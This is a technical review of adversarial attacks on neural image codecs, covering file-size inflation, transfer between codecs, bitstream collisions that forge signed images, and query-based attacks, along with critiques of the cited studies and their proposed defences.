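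with $c_0 = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and every other $c$ equal to 1. This is a fixed weighted sum of pixels, so a network layer can compute it without any training. JPEG then divides each weight by an entry in a quantization table and rounds the result. Large entries discard more, and the table usually has its largest entries at the finest patterns, where viewers notice the loss least.

DCT-Net consists of fixed cosine-transform layers, a quantization table, and a small entropy model. Only the entropy model needs training. Liu and colleagues made five versions, with JPEG quality factors $Q$ of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. A higher $Q$ means smaller table entries and a larger file.

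Liu and colleagues chose DCT-Net as their substitute because its simple architecture and light training let them produce attacked pictures quickly. A full neural codec would be a stronger substitute, since it would presumably share more of the target's weaknesses. It would also be slower to train and attack, because each attack step runs forwards and backwards through the whole network. By choosing DCT-Net, they in effect assumed that pictures that need many bits in JPEG will also need many bits in other codecs.

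Public neural codecs come already trained, so training time is a weaker argument for DCT-Net than it seems. DCT-Net's remaining advantages are that each attack is fast and requires no guess about the target's design.

### How much of the growth survived

Liu and colleagues ran both attacks on the same 24 Kodak photographs. For three of their targets, the table gives the size of the attacked file divided by the size of the original. "Autoregressive hyperprior" is the Minnen codec. The last column is the fraction of the white-box attack's file growth that the black-box attack achieved without the weights, $(g_b - 1)/(g_w - 1)$, where $g_w$ is the white-box size ratio and $g_b$ the black-box one.

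| Target | White-box growth | Black-box growth | Share of excess that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive hyperprior, quality 1 | 56.326 | 1.382 | 0.7% |
| Autoregressive hyperprior, quality 6 | 17.065 | 1.947 | 5.9% |
| Factorized, quality 6 | 2.541 | 1.548 | 36% |

The share in the last column is fifty times higher for the factorized codec than for the autoregressive one, mostly because the codecs differ in how badly they fail when the attacker has their weights. The white-box column ranges from 2.5 to 56, while I-FGSM-style attacks on DCT-Net increased file sizes on the three targets by more similar amounts (38%, 95% and 55%).

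For denial of service, the absolute growth matters more. If an attacker controls a fraction $s$ of the pictures on a system and makes each one $g$ times larger, total storage grows by a factor of $1 + s(g-1)$. If the attacker controls 1% of the pictures and the system uses the autoregressive codec at quality 6, the white-box attack adds 16% to total storage and the black-box attack adds less than 1%. Uploading each of the attacker's pictures twice would add slightly more than the best black-box result in the study. The black-box attack falls far short of filling a disk, but it would still have some use against a service that limits the number of uploads and not their size.

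### Choosing among five substitutes

Even these modest figures favour the attacker, because Liu and colleagues tried all five versions of DCT-Net and reported the best one for each target, which they could identify only after seeing how the target responded. Their threat model allows unlimited queries, and trying five versions takes very few. An attacker who couldn't query the target would have to pick a version blindly and would usually do worse. Liu and colleagues also chose the best version using the same photographs as the final score, so chance probably raises the reported maximum a little. A fairer test would choose the substitute on some pictures and measure the file-size growth on others. The paper's appendix gives results for all five versions, which show how much worse the attack does with a poor choice.

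An attacker can narrow the choice of substitute in advance, because transfer improved when the substitute's bitrate was close to the target's. JPEG's rounding may explain why. In its standard brightness table at $Q = 50$, the entry for the finest pattern is 99, so that pattern's weight rounds to zero unless it exceeds 49.5. At $Q = 90$, the entry is about 20 and the threshold about 10. Changing every pixel by 2.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, in an arrangement that exactly matches the finest pattern, moves the weight by about 16. That is enough to cross the threshold at $Q = 90$ but far too little at $Q = 50$.

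An attack computed at $Q = 90$ can therefore put all of its allowed perturbation into fine detail that a low-bitrate codec discards. At a low $Q$, the attack has to change coarser patterns or weights that already lie near a threshold. This would also explain why the black-box attack had less effect on the autoregressive codec at quality 1 than at quality 6.

### Why the largest failures did not transfer

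Wu and colleagues later traced where the extra bits come from. They ran a white-box file-size attack, then replaced the attacked signals in the entropy model with clean ones, one branch at a time. A large drop in bitrate means the attack acted through that branch.

| Codec | Attacked | With clean hyperprior | With clean latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé2016 (factorized) | 1.07 | – | 0.44 |
| Ballé2018 (hyperprior) | 3.36 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
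| Minnen (hyperprior and context) | 13.67 | 0.84 | 13.51 |
| Cheng2020 (attention version) | 3.47 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Zou2022 (transformer-based) | 20.00 | 3.55 | 19.92 |

In the Minnen codec, nearly all the damage came through the hyperprior. Under attack, latent values were on average 36 away from their predicted centres, and the average predicted standard deviation was 19.7. A value with those averages would take about 8 bits to encode, although an estimate from averages is only rough. With a clean hyperprior, the average distance was 0.27 and the average standard deviation was 0.35. Restoring the clean latent made almost no difference because the predictions were still wrong, and restoring the context features made no difference at all.

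This plausibly explains the numbers in *MALICE*. The white-box attack on the autoregressive codec finds inputs that cause large errors in one particular trained hyperprior. A gradient computed on DCT-Net carries no information about that network, so the attack would trigger the same failure only by chance. A factorized codec has no hyperprior, so the attacker can only make its latent values less likely. DCT-Net can find changes that do this, since extra detail tends to produce unlikely values in any codec. The two attacks would then have much more similar effects on file size, as in the bottom row of Liu and colleagues' results.

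Another result from Wu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. When they tailored the attack to one quality setting of the Minnen codec, file size increased by an average of 8.52 bits per pixel. Their attack on all settings at once increased it by 1.16, about 14% as much. For the factorized codec, the increases were 0.297 and 0.211, so the attack on all settings kept 71% of the effect. These averages cover six mixtures of file-size and distortion attacks. Both attacks are white-box, so the comparison doesn't test transfer, but it suggests that the worst failures of a strong entropy model depend on its particular weights, even within one design.

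Two codecs in that comparison, Cai2022 and Song2021, each cover all bitrates with one adjustable network. Cai2022 kept 69% of its file-size increase, which fell from 7.64 to 5.25 bits per pixel. Its quality settings share most of their weights, so an image that inflates the file at one setting is likely to do so at the others. Song2021, however, kept only 39% of its increase.

### Content that is costly for any codec

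The black-box attack in *MALICE* may not exploit a weakness of neural codecs at all. Any compressor needs more bits for a picture with more unpredictable detail, and the neural codecs' files may have grown for that reason alone. The attack also enlarged files made with ordinary JPEG, which has no trained parts, although some of that growth is expected because the attack was computed on an imitation of JPEG.

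Liu and colleagues partly addressed this with a control in which they added random noise to the pictures. The files grew less than they did under the attack, so the pattern of the change matters as well as its strength. But the control can't show whether the attack exploits a flaw in neural codecs or is just a more efficient way of adding detail that takes many bits to encode. Random noise adds such detail inefficiently because much of it is rounded to zero, whereas the attack places its changes where they survive rounding.

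A rough calculation suggests that the attack enlarges files mainly by adding detail that takes many bits to encode, rather than by exploiting a special weakness in the stronger entropy model. At quality 6, the black-box attack enlarged the autoregressive codec's files by 95% and the factorized codec's by 55%. The autoregressive codec has the stronger entropy model, so its files are smaller to begin with. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the factorized design needs about 1.5 times as many bits as the combined autoregressive design for the same quality. If the attack added the same number of bits to both files, 55% growth in the larger file would be about 83% growth in the smaller one, which would account for most of the gap. The estimate is loose because the two codecs do not have exactly the same quality at setting 6.

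The H.266 test by Zhu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They computed a one-step file-size attack on the Minnen codec at quality 2 and compressed the resulting images with H.266. The Minnen files grew from 0.19 to 0.56 bits per pixel, or 2.9 times, and the H.266 files grew from 0.04 to 0.15, or nearly four times. The attack thus had a larger proportional effect on H.266, which uses hand-designed transforms, than on the neural codec whose gradients produced it, although the absolute increase was smaller (0.11 bits per pixel versus 0.37). For a Kodak photograph, the H.266 file grew from about 2 kilobytes to about 7.

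One-step attacks are crude, and this one achieved only a small part of the file-size increase that is possible with access to the weights. Zhu and colleagues made the same codec's files 19.15 times larger with a 40-step attack. The one-step attack transferred fully, perhaps because it exploited nothing specific to the codec. They didn't test whether the 40-step attack transfers, and they had no noise control.

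### Later white-box attacks

Later studies have confirmed that neural codecs are fragile when the attacker has the weights. The table shows how much Zhu and colleagues increased file size using projected gradient descent. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.03 of the full range, or nearly 8 steps out of 255.

| Codec | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 1.58 | 2.44 |
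| Hyperprior | 2.62 | 5.34 |
| Minnen, without context model | 2.48 | 17.73 |
| Minnen | 19.15 | 10.60 |
| Cheng2020, plain version | 3.04 | 14.79 |
| Cheng2020, attention version | 2.27 | 3.73 |

The factorized codec is again the most robust, but the other results are irregular. Removing the context model makes the Minnen design much more robust at low quality but less robust at high quality. An attacker who guessed the design correctly would still not know how much the files would grow. At low quality, the attacks also barely changed the output. The Minnen codec's files grew 19-fold, while the PSNR of its reconstructions rose by 0.85%.

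*Fast Test-Time Refinement* later reported higher figures, with an average of 17.97 bits per pixel over five codecs, two of them recent, when each pixel value could change by up to 16 steps. An uncompressed picture takes 24 bits per pixel, so little of the compression is left. These figures are estimates from the entropy model, because encoding some of the attacked pictures exactly would have taken too long. The slow encoding may itself be a denial-of-service risk, since a server that tries to encode such a picture loses computing time as well as disk space.

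In their 2026 benchmark, Bychkov and colleagues included an objective that directly maximises bits per pixel, and found that it markedly raised the codecs' bitrates. In *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024), the attacker instead tampers with the codec itself, so that a hidden trigger in a picture increases its file size.

### Defences

To defend against their own attack, Liu and colleagues proposed a codec that combines attention modules with a plain factorized entropy model, and found it the most stable of the designs they tested. Lu and colleagues see a recurring trade-off here, in which stronger statistical modelling improves compression but makes a codec more sensitive to inputs that don't fit the model.

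Retraining can also help. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the Minnen codec on attacked pictures, white-box file-size growth at quality 2 fell from 19.15 to 1.44, but the rate-distortion loss on ordinary pictures rose by 34%. The remaining growth is close to what DCT-Net achieved without the codec's weights, and may be roughly how much extra detail enlarges any codec's files.

*Fast Test-Time Refinement* adjusts each picture just before compression, without changing the codec's weights. It takes one gradient step that lowers the estimated bitrate and the distortion together. Against attackers who knew about the defence, this reduced the average bitrate from 17.97 to between 11.6 and 11.8 bits per pixel. The reduction was much larger on DCAE, a recent codec, where the bitrate fell from 14.29 to between 1.1 and 1.3 bits per pixel.

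A simpler defense is for the operator to check each file's size, which is available as soon as encoding finishes and can be estimated beforehand from the entropy model. If a file is far too large, the operator could switch to JPEG for that picture, lower the quality or reject the upload. These measures don't repair the codec, but they limit the damage from an attack that makes files 50 times larger. A 40% increase is harder to catch because ordinary photographs differ in size by more than that.

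### Has anyone repeated the black-box test?

No later study appears to have repeated the black-box part of *MALICE* on neural codecs. Bychkov and colleagues had a bitrate objective, but they used only their reconstruction objective for the transfer matrix and the query attacks. Wu and colleagues tested transfer only between quality settings of one codec. In their October 2026 survey, Lu and colleagues cite general papers on classifiers to support their passage on transfer between compression architectures.

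The evidence on black-box file growth therefore comes from one substitute model, which resembles JPEG more than it resembles any of its targets. Nobody seems to have computed a file-size attack on one hyperprior codec and measured the growth on another. That test would be the most likely to reveal a shared weakness, and DCT-Net's poor results provide little evidence about whether one exists.

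## Forged images that compress to the same file

A bitstream collision occurs when two different-looking pictures compress to the same bits. Madden and colleagues produced collisions on three public codecs whose weights they held, then tested each forged picture on the other two. About nine in ten or more forgeries still collided when transferred between the two codecs with factorized entropy models, but none did between either of those and the hyperprior codec. No distortion or file-size test has shown such a clean split between related and unrelated codecs, but there are good reasons to doubt the high figures.

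### What a forger gains

Suppose a camera compresses each photograph, computes a hash of the file (a short fingerprint) and signs the hash. Anyone who receives an uncompressed picture can check it by compressing it and comparing hashes. A forged picture that compresses to the same file as the original passes this check, even though the hash function and the signature both work correctly. Madden and colleagues point out that the signer can exploit this too, by producing the second picture and claiming to have signed that one.

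Anyone who opens the compressed file sees a picture that resembles the original, not the forgery, because identical bits decode to identical pictures. A collision therefore helps a forger only where people trust an uncompressed picture because it compresses to the right file. Checking this requires a working encoder, so the forger can probably get one too. White-box access, or at least unlimited queries, is thus more plausible here than for most attacks on codecs.

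All lossy compressors have collisions because they discard information, but with JPEG the colliding pictures look alike. At quality factor 50, using the standard brightness table, JPEG divides the weight of each block's flat pattern by 16 and rounds the result to an integer. That weight is eight times the block's average brightness, so two blocks that round to the same integer have averages within 2 steps of each other on the 0-to-255 scale. A face and a landscape can't meet that limit across a whole picture. Neural encoders don't guarantee that colliding pictures look alike.

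### The masked gradient method

With $f$ for the encoder, $x$ for the unrelated source picture and $x_{\text{tgt}}$ for the target, the attack reduces the distance between the two latents,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x_{\text{tgt}}) \rVert.$$

Madden and colleagues tried to forge such images with two ordinary gradient attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, but both failed. Either the latents never got close enough for the bits to match, or the altered picture turned into the target. The second failure happens because, with this encoder, editing one patch of the picture mostly affects the same patch of the reconstruction, so the easiest way to match the target's latent is to copy the target patch by patch.

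Their solution is to let the attack alter only some of the pixels. Each step is

$$x \leftarrow x - \mu\, \mathcal{M}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size and the mask $\mathcal{M}$ sets the gradient to zero everywhere except on a regular grid. The grid that worked best has a horizontal spacing of one pixel and a vertical spacing of three, which amounts to every third row. The other two thirds of the picture keep their source values, and the free pixels have to cancel out their effect on the latent.

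After each step, the attacker compresses the picture and stops if the result is bit-for-bit identical to the target's file. Madden and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps on the factorized codecs and 20,000 on the hyperprior codec. They didn't cap the size of the change to the picture, so only stopping early limits it.

A third of the pixels is enough, perhaps because at low bitrates the attacker can still adjust more values than they have to match. The test pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 colour values, and the mask leaves about 66,000 of these free. InterDigital's *Image compression*, the documentation for the pretrained codecs in the CompressAI library, mentions 192 latent channels as the usual choice at low bitrates, which gives a latent of 16 by 16 by 192, or 49,152 values. At higher bitrates the usual choice is 320 channels, or 81,920 values, which is more than the attacker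 can adjust.

The comparison with PGD was not quite even, because PGD had to keep its changes within a limit of 0.1 and the masked attack had no limit. But PGD still did poorly with a looser limit. When it reached a 5% success rate, its pictures' MS-SSIM similarity to the source had fallen to 0.02, where 1 means identical. The masked attack's pictures, including failed attempts, averaged between 0.71 and 0.75 for similarity to the source and between 0.11 and 0.18 for similarity to the target. The forgeries thus look like noisy versions of the source. That is good enough to pass off one scene as another, but the changes are much cruder than the nearly invisible ones in distortion attacks.

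A forger may not be able to save these pictures as image files. On the hyperprior codec, successful forgeries of CelebA images (photographs of celebrities' faces) had an average root-mean-square distance of 1.89 per pixel from the target. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the maximum distance is 1, or 1.73 if the measure adds up a pixel's three colours. Either Madden and colleagues measured distance on a rescaled range, or the attack pushed some pixels beyond the range an image file can hold. Their published algorithm does not clip values or round them to 8 bits, and either operation could undo the collision because the attack needs every bit of the compressed file to match.

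### Success with the weights in hand

One factorized codec uses generalized divisive normalization (GDN) between its convolutional layers. The other is identical except that it uses ReLU, a simpler function that replaces negative values with zero. The third codec is the hyperprior design of Ballé and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced an exact match on CelebA, ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs) and the Kodak set.

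| Codec and quality setting | CelebA | ImageNet | Kodak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either factorized codec, 1 to 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Either factorized codec, 4 | 32 | 94 | 92 |
| Hyperprior, 1 | 19 | 5 | 33 |
| Hyperprior, 2 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Hyperprior, 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, 5 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JPEG, any quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher quality setting preserves more of the picture, which makes it harder to get two different pictures to compress to the same file. Madden and colleagues argue that the vulnerable settings are the ones that matter, because these codecs compress more than JPEG only below quality 5. But they compare file sizes without holding picture quality equal. The attack didn't work at quality 5 or above, where a neural codec can still be worth using if its pictures look better than JPEG's at the same file size.

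The hyperprior codec is harder to attack partly because the side information has to match as well as the rounded latent. The diagrams in InterDigital's *compressai.models* show that the codec computes the side information from the latent before rounding. Two pictures with identical rounded latents can therefore still produce different files, if the small differences that rounding removes are enough to change a value in the side information.

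Madden and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why neural codecs are vulnerable and JPEG isn't. They model pictures as independent random pixels with unit variance, and show that if a codec uses an orthogonal transform, colliding pictures are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart per pixel. In that model, however, two completely unrelated pictures are also $\sqrt{2}$ apart on average, so the bound excludes very little. For a neural encoder the bound becomes $\sqrt{2}\,C$, where

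$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\lVert x - y \rVert}{\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert}.$$

An encoder that continuously maps 196,608 values to 49,152 must send some different pictures to the same latent, so $C$ is infinite and the bound sets no limit. JPEG's resistance is easier to understand from the block averages above.

### All or nothing between codecs

To test transfer, Madden and colleagues took forgeries made on one codec and compressed them with another. A forgery transferred if the second codec compressed it and the target picture to the same file, even if that file differed from the one the first codec produced.

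| Attack computed on | Tested on | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized, GDN | Factorized, ReLU | 96.7% | 90.3% |
| Factorized, ReLU | Factorized, GDN | 95.6% | 89.9% |
| Factorized, GDN | Hyperprior | 0% | 0% |
| Factorized, ReLU | Hyperprior | 0% | 0% |
| Hyperprior | Factorized, GDN | 0% | 0% |
| Hyperprior | Factorized, ReLU | 0% | 0% |

Collision is a much stricter test of transfer than distortion or file size, because it fails if a single latent value rounds differently. An attack on distortion or file size can lose half its strength on a new codec and still do damage. If each of the 49,152 latent values matched independently with the same probability, the chance of a mismatch at any one value would have to be below one in a million for 96.7% of the pictures to collide. The real requirement is looser, since many latent values at low bitrates are reliably zero, but the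 two codecs must still agree extremely closely.

This strict criterion also makes the zeros hard to interpret. A forgery that matched all but three latent values on the hyperprior codec would count as a failure, just like one that matched none. Comparing the files bit by bit wouldn't help much, because in arithmetic coding one changed value can alter everything after it in the file. A count of mismatched latent values would show how close the forgeries came, but Madden and colleagues don't report one.

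Some of the zeros may also be based on very few pictures. Only successful forgeries can be tested for transfer, and on the hyperprior codec at most 19% of attempts succeeded on CelebA and 5% on ImageNet. Madden and colleagues don't say how many pictures they attacked or which quality setting they used for the transfer test. If they attacked 100 ImageNet pictures at quality 1, they had about five hyperprior forgeries to test. Even if the true transfer rate were 30%, all five would fail to transfer about one time in six. The zeros in the other direction are much more reliable because there were many forgeries on the factorized codecs.

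### Were the two factorized codecs independent?

Nothing in training makes separate codecs arrange their latents alike, so it would be surprising if two independently trained codecs agreed exactly on nine out of ten forgeries. Madden and colleagues don't say how either factorized codec was trained or whether the two share any weights.

The white-box success rates of the two factorized codecs are identical at every quality setting and on every dataset, including 32%, 94% and 92% at quality 4. Chance should have produced at least small differences. Both labels may have referred to the same network in some of the runs, but the average distances between the forgeries and their targets differ between the two codecs. Separately trained versions also seem to exist. Kaira, a software package that wraps CompressAI's models, lists the ReLU version as a separate pretrained codec, although this doesn't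 show which weights the experiment used.

The pattern is odd even if the two codecs were independent. The attack matches the encoder's output, so a shared encoder design should help it transfer. In the usual versions of these codecs, the factorized GDN codec and the hyperprior codec have the same kind of encoder, including the GDN layers, while the factorized ReLU codec has different layers. Yet forgeries transferred between the two factorized codecs and never between the factorized GDN codec and the hyperprior codec. The hyperprior codec's extra side information may explain why forgeries failed on it, but it can't explain why hyperprior forgeries failed on the factorized codecs, which have no side information to match.

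The experiment is therefore weak evidence that guessing the codec family is enough for an attacker. It would be more convincing to train several factorized codecs from different random starting points and report both the exact matches between them and the number of latent values that differ.

### When the arithmetic is less precise

Madden and colleagues could not produce any collisions at first. The cause was TF32, a fast mode on Nvidia graphics processors that keeps about three significant digits of the numbers it multiplies, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven. With TF32 on, the distance between the latents became just as small as with it off, but the files hardly ever matched. The attack worked once they switched TF32 off.

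A tiny remaining difference between two latent values matters if they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the target's value is 2.4996 and the forgery's is 2.5003, the first rounds to 2 and the second to 3. Less precise arithmetic makes it harder for the attack to remove the last few of these mismatches.

This is hard to reconcile with the transfer results. Replacing the GDN layers with ReLU should disturb the latent far more than TF32 does, but more than 89% of the collisions survived that change. The findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the TF32 result concerns the search for collisions and the transfer result concerns collisions already found. Madden and colleagues could have connected the two by making forgeries in full precision and recompressing them with TF32 on, but they report no such test.

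They turned the observation into a defence that stores some of the latent values or weights in half precision (16 bits). At quality 1, this cut the attack's success rate to zero for all three codecs on both CelebA and ImageNet. However, they tested the defence only against the original attack, not one adapted to it.

An attack adapted to half precision could well succeed, because half precision makes collisions harder to find but leaves most of them in place. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring half-precision numbers are only 1/128 apart, while the interval that rounds to a single integer is a whole unit wide. An attacker could compute the gradients in full precision and use the half-precision codec only to check whether the compressed bits match. They could also aim for the target's rounded latent instead of its exact one. This would push each value towards the middle of its rounding interval,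 up to half a unit from either edge, so small arithmetic errors would matter much less.

An attacker who has the right weights but doesn't know the target's hardware may still fail. *Streamable Neural Video Compression* (2026) reports that the fast arithmetic units on Nvidia processors are not guaranteed to give bit-exact results across processor models, partly because Nvidia's software picks different algorithms for different chips. A forgery that collides on the attacker's machine may therefore not collide on the target's, and an attacker who can't query the target would have no way of knowing.

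Honest users face the same difficulty. Madden and colleagues say that anyone with the same half-precision codec can recreate the signed file, but InterDigital warns that floating-point operations are not reproducible and that its models do not support encoding on one device and decoding on another. A signature check that compresses the original picture on a different machine could therefore reject it. The established remedy, described in *Nonlinear Transform Coding* (2020), is to run the entropy model in integer arithmetic so that sender and receiver compute identical probabilities. A signature check would also need the encoder to produce the same bits on every machine, but then the forger would no longer have to guess the hardware.

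## Attacks that only query the codec

Nobody appears to have published a query attack that seriously harms a neural codec. Bychkov and colleagues adapted two well-known attacks on image classifiers, NES and Square Attack, and allowed each 10,000 queries per image. Both produced "only negligible degradation". This is limited evidence of safety, because it covers only two general-purpose methods and one objective, and both methods use very little of the information in a codec's output. The codecs were public, so this was again a simulated black box.

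### NES

NES, short for natural evolution strategies, estimates the gradient that an attacker without the weights can't compute. The obvious alternative is to nudge each pixel value up and down and compare the outputs, which takes two queries per value. For a classifier that accepts colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, a single gradient would take 536,406 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) quote this figure in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

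Their method nudges all the values at once, in random directions. With $F$ for the quantity the attacker wants to increase, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(x+\sigma u_i) - F(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i,$$

where each $u_i$ is an array of random numbers from a standard bell curve, as large as the picture, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the probe. If $F$ is higher at $x+\sigma u_i$ than at $x-\sigma u_i$, the estimate moves towards $u_i$, and otherwise it moves away. Over many pairs, the random parts tend to cancel and the direction of the gradient remains. The attacker then takes a PGD step using the sign of the estimate, and starts again from the new picture.

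Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step and a $\sigma$ of 0.001, for pixel values from 0 to 1. They made an ImageNet classifier give a chosen wrong label to 99.2% of pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only its top label, without a score, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries. They also made Google Cloud Vision, a closed product, label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

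### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel of each stripe up or down by the full limit $\epsilon$. Each later step picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets the change across the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The attacker keeps the square if the reply is better than the best so far and discards it otherwise.

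The squares start at 5% of the picture's area and halve in area eight times over 10,000 queries, on a fixed schedule. On a Kodak photograph, the side of a square would shrink from about 140 pixels to about 9. The attack progresses quickly with large squares, then refines the result with small ones.

Squares suit convolutional networks because each filter in the first layer covers a small square window, and a change affects the filter's output most when it fills the window. A 10 by 10 square contains 36 different 5 by 5 windows, while a 5 by 20 rectangle of the same area contains only 16. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with scattered pixels of random sign, the average number of queries against one classifier rose from 73 to 401.

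Against three ImageNet classifiers, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of pictures and needed between 31 and 197 queries on average. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is easier than producing the chosen labels in the NES experiments. For one classifier the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone often fooled it. The encoders of most neural codecs also begin with convolutional layers, so it was reasonable to try Square Attack on them.

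### The test on codecs

Bychkov and colleagues replaced the classifier's loss with their reconstruction objective, the distance between the attacked picture and its reconstruction. They chose the attacks' settings much as they had for the white-box attacks. They measured the damage by δSSIM, the structural similarity the codec loses when it reproduces the attacked picture instead of the original. White-box attacks with the same objective had an average δSSIM between 0.133 and 0.337, depending on the codec and its setting. The query attacks had a negligible effect by comparison. Bychkov and colleagues conclude that the question of how to build an efficient query attack on a codec "remains open".

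This low score is puzzling because the objective rewards noise that the codec erases. Square Attack's opening stripes should therefore improve the objective on the first query. If they change each value by 8 steps out of 255 and the codec removes them completely, the structural similarity in a perfectly flat area falls from 1 to about 0.48. Square Attack keeps only changes that improve the objective, so by that measure it could not finish below its starting score.

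Much of the white-box score seems to come from this effect. On the hyperprior codec at its lowest quality, the average δSSIM was 0.154, but the codec damped the change, with a ΔSSIM of −0.117. A query attack that only added noise of the same strength should therefore have scored well above zero at low bitrates. Perhaps the query attacks had a tighter limit on the size of the change, or something else in the set-up lowered their scores. Bychkov and colleagues report the number of queries but not the limit or which pictures they attacked.

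Even at face value, the result doesn't show that the codecs are safe. White-box attacks have found harmful inputs for the same codecs, so such inputs exist and the query attacks missed them. A different search might find them. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran four query attacks on one classifier of handwritten digits, with 10,000 queries each. The classifier's accuracy was 94.9% under the weakest attack, which on its own would have made the classifier seem almost invulnerable. Its accuracy was 75.8% and 32.4% under the next two attacks, and 2.4% under Square Attack.

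### How far 10,000 queries go on a large picture

A Kodak photograph has 1,179,648 colour values, and NES has to learn how the damage depends on all of them. A rough calculation, which neither the NES paper nor the benchmark makes, shows how little it learns. Suppose the damage is a linear function of the pixel values near the starting picture. Each pair of probes then reveals the slope in one random direction out of $N$ dimensions. After $n$ pairs, the estimate contains the true gradient plus a random error about $\sqrt{N/n}$ times as long, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

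$$\cos\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+N}}.$$

With 10,000 queries, or 5,000 pairs, the cosine is about 0.065, where 1 would be a perfect estimate. A step along the estimate therefore does about 6.5% as much damage as an equally long step along the true gradient. For a classifier that takes 224 by 224 pixel pictures, the same number of queries gives a cosine of about 0.18. Reaching 0.18 on the Kodak photograph would take about 78,000 queries. A real attack does worse at each step, because the gradient changes with the picture and the attacker has to spread the queries over many steps.

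Picture size can't be the whole explanation, though. The classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked takes 268,203 values, and by the same formula their median of 11,550 queries gives a cosine of only 0.15. That is about twice the figure for a Kodak photograph, yet their attack nearly always worked. The benchmark also includes a set of pictures with exactly 268,203 values, and if the query attacks ran on those, a larger dimension can't explain their results on that set.

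A poor estimate is probably less of a problem when attacking a classifier, because the attacker only has to push the picture across a boundary to make the label wrong, and many small gains can add up to that. A codec has no such boundary, so partial progress causes only partial damage, and a viewer may not notice an attack that achieves 6.5% of the possible damage.

Searching over fewer numbers is not enough either. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) had NES choose the sizes and positions of 50 squares instead of individual pixel values, but NES still failed on 14.9% to 29.6% of pictures, depending on the classifier.

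### Why small probes may find nothing

Unlike classifiers, codecs are built to return their input. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, write the reconstruction as $f(x) = x + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a small error for ordinary pictures. They divide the possible inputs into a wide "identity region", where $\eta$ stays small, and a narrow "amplification region", where the codec greatly enlarges some changes to the input.

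In the identity region, a query attack gets little guidance. If a codec returned its input exactly, an attacker who changed the picture by $\delta$ and measured the squared difference between the two reconstructions would get $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Following the gradient, $2\delta$, would only enlarge the existing change, without showing which pattern the codec would amplify. The benchmark's reconstruction objective would be zero for every query. Real codecs aren't exact, so there is some signal, but it lies in small variations of $\eta$ that a noisy estimate can easily miss.

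Leaving the identity region can be slow even with exact gradients. Liang and colleagues report that white-box distortion attacks typically take tens to hundreds of steps. They attempted a harder attack, which makes the codec output a different picture of the attacker's choice. Against LALIC, a recent codec, an attack with a step size of 0.005 was still stuck near the identity region after 500 steps, while one with a step size of 0.01 escaped. An attacker using NES would have to cross the same flat region with a much less accurate estimate of the gradient.

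*Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* reports that attacks built over hundreds of steps often fail after one or two steps in the opposite direction, and hypothesizes that harmful inputs form a thin, curved tube. If so, random search is badly suited to attacking codecs, because most random changes to a half-built attack would push it out of the tube. In one test on the codec DCAE, adding random noise of up to 0.04 to successfully attacked images raised the average quality of the reconstructions from 13.0 to 19.1 dB.

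The evidence for a thin tube is not strong. The single step that repairs a picture can change each pixel value by about 10 out of 255, while the strongest attack of that kind was limited to 16. A region that takes such a large step to leave may not be thin. The hypothesis also rests entirely on gradient attacks, and no one has measured how often a random change harms or helps.

Chen and Ma's universal perturbation suggests the opposite, since it means that at least some harmful patterns don't depend closely on the picture. An attacker could therefore use all the queries for many pictures to find one shared perturbation, instead of starting afresh each time. Bychkov and colleagues didn't test this.

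### Rounding and file size

Nobody seems to have tried a proper query attack on file size. Liu and colleagues rejected an exhaustive search because there are too many possible changes and each query requires a full run of the codec, which is slow when the codec has a context model.

Rounding makes such an attack harder. Suppose a latent value is 0.3, which the codec stores as 0. If one probe raises it to 0.4 and the paired probe lowers it to 0.2, both still round to 0. If no other value crosses a rounding boundary either, the two files have equal lengths and the pair of queries contributes nothing to the gradient estimate. When a few values do cross, the length changes by whole bytes and may go up or down by chance.

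Larger probes help. If the same latent value moves by 0.3 each way, it rounds to 1 in one probe and 0 in the other, so the file size can change. NES copes with rounding fairly well because it estimates the slope of the codec's average output over many noisy copies of the picture. That average changes smoothly even when the output jumps. But averaging over widely spread copies hides fine structure, so the probes may miss a narrow harmful region.

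Rounding also affects the input image. A $\sigma$ of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, so if the attacker has to send ordinary 8-bit image files, about 95% of the values in each probe round back to their original values. Any attacker who uploads pictures to a service would need larger probes than the ones that worked on the ImageNet classifier.

An attack on file size may also slow down as it succeeds, because its later queries could take much longer to encode. When Liang and colleagues tried to compress their attacked pictures with HiFi-VRIC, a codec with an autoregressive entropy model, encoding did not finish within their 300-second limit.

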